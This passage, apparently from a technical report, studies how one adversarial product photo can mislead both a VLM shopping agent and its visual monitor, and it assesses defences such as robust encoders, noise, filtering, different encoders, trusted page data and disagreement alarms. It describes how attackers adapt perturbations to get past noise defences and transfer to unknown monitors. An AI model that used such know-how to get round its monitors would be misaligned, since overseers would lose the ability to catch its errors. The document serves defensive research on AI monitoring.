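Seip and Hein argue that existing guard models would not detect the attack, because buying a product is an ordinary action. This is plausible for guards that look for harmful content, but less so for a monitor that compares the purchase with the user's request. They tested two changes to the agent's prompt as defences. One asks the agent to reflect on its choice, which resembles a monitor with the same weights and the same view as the agent. This change lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 67% with Qwen3-VL and by 13 points with EvoCUA, but by only 4 points with Kimi-VL and hardly at all with GLM-4.6V.

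### Models that err alike without an attacker

Language models often make the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. (This is not the Kim group that computed universal perturbations.) When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and in a larger set of open models, so did those with the same architecture. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed.

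Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine language models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without giving them the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself, and a monitor might accept an agent's mistakes for the same reason.

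More judges help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli summarizes such overlap with the effective number of independent votes,

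$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where k is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always fail on the same items. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones.

For two models, the formula becomes $2/(1+\phi)$. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 judge configurations on product data from online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A pair from one family would count as 1.31 votes and a pair from two families as 1.49, so using a second family helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

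To see what a correlation of this size would mean for perturbed images, it can be put into the general formula for the overlap of two kinds of failure:

$$P(\text{both misled}) = a\,m + \phi\,\sqrt{a(1-a)\,m(1-m)}$$

If the agent's and monitor's errors have Kohli's correlation of 0.39 instead of being independent, the share of images that mislead both would rise from 21% to 30% at 8/255. The monitor would then misread 58% of the images that misled the agent, instead of 40%. At 16/255, the share that mislead both would rise only from 63% to 69%.

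That correlation comes from text judges making ordinary errors, so there is no good reason to expect exactly the same one for perturbed images. Two language models may make similar mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, yet use vision encoders that respond very differently to a perturbation. For example, the images that Malik and colleagues computed on CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA versions with AdvXL encoders. The correlation could therefore be much lower for perturbed images than for text.

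The rate at which both models fail could also be higher, because some photographs may be easier to perturb than others for every model. Arokiaraj and colleagues found large differences between photographs on a single VLM. Suppose that half of a set of images are easy to attack, and that these mislead the agent 90% of the time and the monitor 75% of the time. The other half mislead them 14% and 5% of the time. The averages are then 52% and 40%, as in the table for 8/255. Even if the two models fail independently within each half, both misread 34% of the images, compared with 21% if they failed independently across the whole set.

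Seip and Hein point out that a merchant can also check an image before uploading it and keep the best of many attempts. If the merchant keeps only images that mislead several open models, those images are likely to have more in common than a random sample of perturbed photos, and an average over all photos would understate the risk. Natural errors aren't selected this way, so although the studies of language models are a good reason not to assume independence, they can't supply the missing number.

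### A 2×2 test of agent and monitor together

No published experiment appears to have measured how often one perturbed image makes both an agent and a separate visual monitor fail. Tests of a single model or of a guard alone can't measure this. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give the agent and the monitor each either the clean or the perturbed page, and run all four combinations on the same tasks.

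| Agent sees | Monitor sees | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Clean page | Clean page | Ordinary mistakes, missed alarms and false alarms |
| Perturbed page | Clean page | Wrong actions that the monitor misses despite an accurate view |
| Clean page | Perturbed page | Correct actions that the monitor blocks because of the image |
| Perturbed page | Perturbed page | Joint failures |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Researchers would record the agent's wrong actions once and show them to the monitor twice, once with the clean page and once with the perturbed one. Only the monitor's view differs, so any increase in the wrong actions it misses comes from the shared image. Without the second row, researchers might blame the perturbation for wrong actions the monitor would have missed anyway, since Wu's evaluator missed them in 58% of cases without a perturbation.

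Wu and colleagues' experiment had the same four-way structure, with captions in place of pictures, but it was too small for this comparison. The agent went wrong on about 62 first attempts. If the two sets of verdicts were independent samples, the difference between 58% and 68% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Researchers would need about 530 wrong actions to bring that down to 3 points, which would take about 1,700 tasks if the agent goes wrong 31% of the time. They may need fewer if they present the same actions twice, because each action then serves as its own control.

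Researchers could also measure how far the two models' errors overlap beyond chance. Goel and colleagues describe an established measure for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a\,m + (1-a)(1-m)$$

Here k measures agreement beyond chance, not the number of judges. The agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if they err independently. With misreading rates of 52% and 40%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.496. If both models misread the same 34% of images, as in the example with easy and hard photographs, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.76 and k is about 0.53. If the overlap is the 21% expected by chance, k is zero.

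Goel and colleagues criticize this measure because it counts two models as agreeing even when they are wrong in different ways. A monitor could mistake a black coffee machine for a red one and approve it, or mistake it for a game controller and object. The test should therefore also record how each model describes the picture before it acts or gives a verdict.

A useful set of agent-monitor pairs would include two copies of the same model, a guard and the model it was trained from, two VLMs with the same encoder but different language models, and two unrelated VLMs. Comparing these pairs would show how much of the joint failure comes from the encoder. Each pair would need tests with targeted perturbations, untargeted perturbations, and random noise of the same magnitude as a control. The photo should appear at the size it has on a real page, and the monitor should have a fixed, realistic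 instruction, such as checking whether the selected product matches the request. The tests can run on a mock shop with harmless purchases.

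## Ways to keep agent and monitor from failing together

An image causes a joint failure only if it both misleads the agent and keeps the monitor from detecting the problem. Developers can make each model harder to mislead, or make the two less likely to fail on the same images. Researchers have tested most remedies on one model at a time, so the effects on an agent-monitor pair are mostly inferred.

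### Robust encoders

Adversarial training makes an encoder more robust by including perturbed images in its training. At each step, the developer computes the most damaging perturbation for the encoder's current weights θ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x_i+\delta)$$

The developer approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, the same method an attacker uses. Each training step therefore takes several times as much compute as an ordinary one.

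TeCoA, the older of the two robust versions of CLIP, is trained to match perturbed ImageNet images to their text labels. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this training. The labels cover only ImageNet's categories, so the training can distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also depends only on the angles between embeddings, so the training can change their lengths, which VLMs also use. A language model trained on the original CLIP's embeddings may therefore misinterpret even clean images when paired with TeCoA.

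Their own encoder, FARE, needs no labels. For each image x, they minimize

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f(x+\delta) - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where f is the encoder in training and $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original. The perturbed image has to end up close to where the original CLIP places the clean one. Clean images also stay near their old positions, so a developer can swap FARE into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. The training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

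With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 76.2 on clean images across two captioning and two question-answering tasks, and 1.0 on images perturbed by up to 4/255. With FARE, it averaged 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 on perturbed ones. With a version of FARE trained on smaller perturbations, it averaged 71.1 and 20.1, so the developer can choose how much performance on clean images to give up for robustness.

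Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust FARE can become. They used encoders adversarially trained from the start on web images and captions, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to fit them. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder, was the best choice overall. It resembles the AdvXL encoders in their transfer tests but skips the final training on ImageNet.

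The table shows their results for a strong untargeted attack at 8/255 by an attacker who has the weights of the whole VLM. The caption scores are averages over two datasets, and the question-answering scores are averages over four.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
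| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 28 points higher than FARE on captions and 11.7 percentage points higher on questions. It was also more accurate on clean images, but attacks still cut its caption score by more than half.

The averages don't show how much the encoders differ at reading text, which matters for a monitor that reads prices on a screen. On questions about text in clean pictures, LLaVA scored 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 21.0% with AdvXL-H. A robust encoder that reads text poorly could cause more errors on ordinary pages than it prevents on perturbed ones.

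Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the complete VLM. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both scores were zero under attack. The training changed the projector and the language model but not the encoder, so the language model was probably learning to answer from vectors that contained almost no reliable information about the picture.

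With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised scores under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% on questions, but lowered scores on clean images by 4 points and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. When Malik and colleagues let this training change the encoder as well, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1. A developer therefore has to start with a robust encoder and keep it frozen during this training.

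Targeted attacks matter more for joint failure because they can make both models misread an image in the same way. Schlarmann and colleagues reported that FARE fully resisted targeted attacks with small budgets. In a longer attack by Malik and colleagues, FARE resisted only partly at 4/255, and most attacks succeeded at 8/255. The VLMs with AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted the attack at both budgets, but this test used only 25 photographs with three target captions each. The strongest transfer attacks on commercial models usually use a budget of 16/255, twice the largest budget in these tests.

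If the agent and the monitor use the same robust encoder, an adversarial image that still fools one will probably fool the other. Malik and colleagues also put their robust encoder into OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, and it again did better under attack than CLIP or FARE. The robustness evidently comes with the encoder, and the remaining weaknesses probably do too. Nobody appears to have tested whether one perturbed image defeats two VLMs that share a robust encoder. Even if every image that fooled one model also fooled the other, joint failures would be rarer than with ordinary CLIP in both, because they can't outnumber either model's own failures, which the robust encoder reduces.

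Using two different robust encoders should work better, provided they aren't closely related. In Malik's transfer tests, perturbations computed on AdvXL-H did much less damage to AdvXL-G than to AdvXL-H. TeCoA and FARE, which both started from CLIP, would be a poor pair because perturbations from one transferred well to the other.

Pairing an ordinary agent with a monitor that uses a robust encoder makes an attack harder, but a single image could still mislead both, because perturbations computed on a robust encoder also tend to work on ordinary CLIP.

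### Altering the monitor's copy of the image

A developer can also leave both models unchanged and alter the image before it reaches the monitor. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images just before LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder processed them. The noise raised scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of VLMs with robust encoders, and it hardly changed scores on clean images.

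They explain this by how noise changes the encoder's vectors. Noise moved the vectors of perturbed images much further than those of clean images, and it moved them toward the vectors of the clean originals. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a perturbed image and its original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With their robust VLM, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little for noise to correct.

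An attacker who knows about the noise can look for a perturbation that works on average over many random versions of the image. If t is a random transformation, the untargeted objective becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x+\delta),\,p,\,y)\big]$$

Malik and colleagues tested this attacker, and the noise still helped considerably. However, they say the noise does not help against an attacker who fully knows the defence and adapts to it.

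Fixed changes to the image helped less in tests by Shi and colleagues, who perturbed photographs to make Llama Guard 3 Vision raise false alarms. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the guard flagged 78.4% of harmless requests with no defence, 71.2% after JPEG compression, 67.0% after a Gaussian blur and 61.4% after smoothing that averages neighbouring pixels. They conclude that the false signal isn't just a fragile, fine-grained pattern. They had access to the guard's weights, and these results concern false alarms rather than missed detections.

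*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* compares six alterations on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. The table gives average success rates for three targeted attacks with perturbations limited to 16/255, using 100 image pairs for each of six models.

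| Change to the image | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Only 16 levels per colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| Learned purification (DISCO) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

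The strongest attack, IAU-FOA, also lost the smallest share of its successes. DISCO removed 31% of them, compared with 53% of M-Attack-V2's. One likely reason is that IAU-FOA averages over brighter, darker and differently tinted copies of the image while it computes the perturbation. When no defence was used, removing those copies lowered its success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%. An attacker who also averaged over blurred or filtered copies might recover some of the successes that these defences removed.

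The median filter did nearly as well as the learned purifier and is far simpler. It replaces each pixel value with the middle one of the nine values in the 3-by-3 square around it. A line one pixel wide fills only three of those nine places, so the filter replaces it with the background. On a screenshot, this can destroy evidence the monitor needs, such as thin digits in a price. The monitor could avoid this by filtering only the product photo.

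Purification is meant to restore the clean image rather than just blur the attacked one. One common method adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into realistic pictures. If this works, it removes the perturbation along with the noise. *CoDefend* (2025) combines such a purifier with an optimized prompt for the VLM. The paper argues that purification takes less compute than adversarial training and works with any model, which would make it suitable for a monitor that a developer can't retrain.

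It is unclear how well this kind of purifier resists attackers who know about it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that researchers have not yet tested such purifiers, including CoDefend, against attacks that compute gradients through the purifier itself. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) reports that its attack did much better than older ones when the victim used purification, but this comparison between attacks doesn't show how much protection the purifier gave. A generator might also redraw small details incorrectly, which would be a serious fault in a monitor that compares prices.

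All of these alterations do more to prevent joint failure if the agent and the monitor don't receive the same altered copy. If both get the same filtered screenshot, a perturbation that survives the filter reaches both. Adding random noise only to the monitor's copy means the attacker has to find a perturbation that works with and without the noise.

Warning the model in its prompt takes even less effort, but it barely helped in these studies. Malik and colleagues told LLaVA that the image might be, or certainly was, perturbed, and scores under the strong attack hardly improved. Wu and colleagues told their GPT-4o agent to trust the screenshot over the text when the two disagreed, and then to stop if it noticed an inconsistency. Neither instruction reduced the attack's success.

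### A monitor with a different encoder

Choosing a monitor with a different encoder should help most against perturbations fitted to one model. Shi and colleagues' false-alarm images worked at most 3.7% of the time on guards other than the one they were computed on, and perturbations computed on mPLUG-Owl2's adapted encoder hardly affected other VLMs. A merchant who knows only which open VLM the agent uses, and attacks that model alone, could well fail to mislead a different monitor.

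The newer transfer attacks are designed for victims with unknown encoders. In tests by Nie and colleagues, O-Attack used the same three CLIP surrogates throughout and succeeded on at least 62% of images with 23 of the 24 models, which come from more than a dozen developers. IAU-FOA also uses DINOv2 and a small open VLM as surrogates. It succeeded on 75.0% of images with six commercial models and 86.3% with six open ones, over 1,000 pairs per model. So a monitor that avoids CLIP may still use one of the attacker's surrogate encoders, or an encoder that responds to the same features.

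An attacker can easily add surrogates, but the gain is sometimes small. Adding a fourth CLIP encoder raised O-Attack's average success rate across six models from 81.4% to only 82.2%.

Measured resistance to attack is a better basis for choosing a monitor than the name of its encoder. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor, O-Attack misleads both on at least 58.8% of images. With Seed 2.0 as the monitor, it misleads both on somewhere between 26.4% and 49.2%. Seed does better here because it fails less often, whether or not its errors are independent of GPT-5.4's. This advantage could disappear with the next attack, since earlier gaps like this between models have narrowed quickly.

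Giving the monitor a different language model from the agent's but the same vision encoder is a weaker remedy. Arokiaraj and colleagues found signs that the language model can sometimes suppress a false signal from the encoder, but the clearest cases were nine photographs on one VLM. A single perturbation misled both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 on more than 90% of captions, even though the versions tested had different language models.

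A developer who uses a second model family also has to test, update and pay for it separately, and may have to accept a monitor that is less accurate on ordinary pages.

### Evidence that a perturbation can't reach

A perturbed photo can't change the price in the page's code or the amount on the order form. So if the user asked for the cheapest coffee machine, a monitor that reads every price as text can detect when the agent picks a more expensive one.

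Who wrote the text matters, though. Wu and colleagues divide a web page into a trusted part, such as the platform's own interface, and an untrusted part that the attacker can edit. For example, a seller writes the product description as well as uploading the photo. When the attacker could add one piece of text to a listing instead of altering an image, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks, compared with 31% for the image attack through the open captioner. Having GPT-4o paraphrase untrusted text before the agent read it reduced the captioner attack's success only from 31% to 27.5%.

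A monitor in the web shop would therefore do best to use information from the platform. It could read the item number from the action log, look up the price in the shop's database, and compare the total in the cart with the other offers. The cart shows the effect of the agent's actions, so checking it works even if the agent's account of what it saw is wrong. The check has to happen before the purchase is final, and it requires access that many websites don't provide.

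If the monitor uses only such evidence, the perturbation can make the agent fail but not the monitor. The monitor will still make ordinary mistakes, as Wu's evaluator did even with a clean caption.

Some requests also can't be checked against reliable text, which covers prices, quantities, addresses and account names well but colour, condition and style poorly. If the user wants a red machine and the seller's description says "red", the photo may be the only evidence that it isn't.

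Wu and colleagues did not test action logs or effects on the system as defences. Their tests with pictures of different sizes suggest that accurate text helps, but the researchers gave the text to the model choosing a picture, so a monitor might benefit by a different amount.

### Alarms based on disagreement

A developer can have two vision systems describe the same picture and raise an alarm when the descriptions disagree, rather than relying on the monitor's verdict alone. This should catch a perturbation that misleads only one system or misleads each differently, but it misses one that makes both report the same false content.

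The closest published test is a consistency check that Wu and colleagues tried against their own attack on the agent's open captioner. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the open captioner's whenever the two conflicted. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to nearly zero.

This worked because the attacker had fitted the perturbation to the open captioner. To defeat the check, they would have to mislead GPT-4o's own captions. Wu and colleagues estimate how far this could go by following false content from one component to the next. For a connection e between two components, they define

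$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

where c is an output that passes along the connection and $p_e$ is the distribution of such outputs. AdvIn(c) is 1 if a component that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. If 80% of captions are false in the intended way and the agent acts on half of them, λ is 0.8 after the captioner and 0.4 after the agent. No later component can raise the attack's success above λ unless the attacker misleads that component too.

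Their attack on CLIP put the false content into 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so they give 38% as an upper bound on the attack's success with the check in place. The actual rate could be lower, since the agent doesn't act on every false caption. Newer attacks transfer better to commercial models than this 2024 attack did, so the bound for the same check would probably be higher today.

The check also requires many model calls. About 70% of the web pages in Wu's tests had more than ten images, and GPT-4o had to caption each image separately. A monitor could make fewer calls by checking only the item the agent is about to buy.

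No one appears to have published a test of an alarm that compares two different encoders on perturbed screenshots. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, study a related detector that uses a single encoder. It compares an image and three slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured copies with a fixed set of general text prompts, such as descriptions of objects and scenes. A small network then uses the pattern of similarities, and how much it changes between copies, to classify the image as perturbed or not.

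The measure is the chance that the detector gives a perturbed image a higher score than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. This chance was between 91% and almost 100% when the detector had trained on the same type of attack, and at least 90% on types it hadn't seen. When the attacker took the detector into account, the averages were 79% and 84% on two datasets. These results come from datasets of small images, and the attacks targeted the same CLIP model that the detector used. It isn't clear how well the detector would work on screenshots, or on perturbations computed on other encoders.

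In one test, the changes between copies were the most useful addition to the basic similarity features. This fits Malik's finding that noise moves the vectors of perturbed images further than those of clean ones. The extra copies require four passes through the encoder and raised the time per image on a data-centre chip from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In the same test, the detector caught 93% of perturbed images at a threshold that also flagged 5% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 is perturbed, the detector would raise about 54 false alarms for every real one. A disagreement alarm would have the same problem, because two VLMs often describe an ordinary picture differently. Asking both models a narrow question, such as what colour the selected product is, should produce fewer accidental disagreements than comparing whole captions.

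### Lower failure rates or less dependence

The table separates the two ways a remedy can reduce joint failure. Most entries on dependence are inferences from tests of single models.

| Remedy | Each model's own failure rate | Dependence between their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same robust encoder in both | Lower for both | Probably still high |
| Unrelated robust encoders | Lower for both | Probably lower |
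| Random noise or filtering for the monitor only | Lower for the monitor | Somewhat lower |
| Different ordinary encoder in the monitor | Depends on the model chosen | Lower for fitted perturbations, much less so for broadly transferring ones |
| Trusted text and system records instead of the image | Lower for the monitor where they settle the question | Much lower |
| Disagreement alarm | Unchanged | Unchanged, but catches errors that the models don't share |

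Making the agent's and monitor's failures independent removes a larger share of joint failures when each model fails less often. Suppose an image misleads each model with probability p, and a misled monitor always misses the agent's error. The joint failure rate is p if both models fail on exactly the same images and p² if they fail independently. Independence therefore removes 20% of joint failures at p = 0.8, where the rate falls from 80% to 64%, and 70% at p = 0.3, where it falls from 30% to 9%.

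O-Attack's success rates on whole pictures are so high that replacing the monitor's encoder with another ordinary one would achieve little. The developer would gain more from a robust encoder or from evidence outside the picture. Failure rates are probably lower on a real page, where the photo is small and the text around it contradicts the false content, which would make a second, unrelated vision system more valuable.
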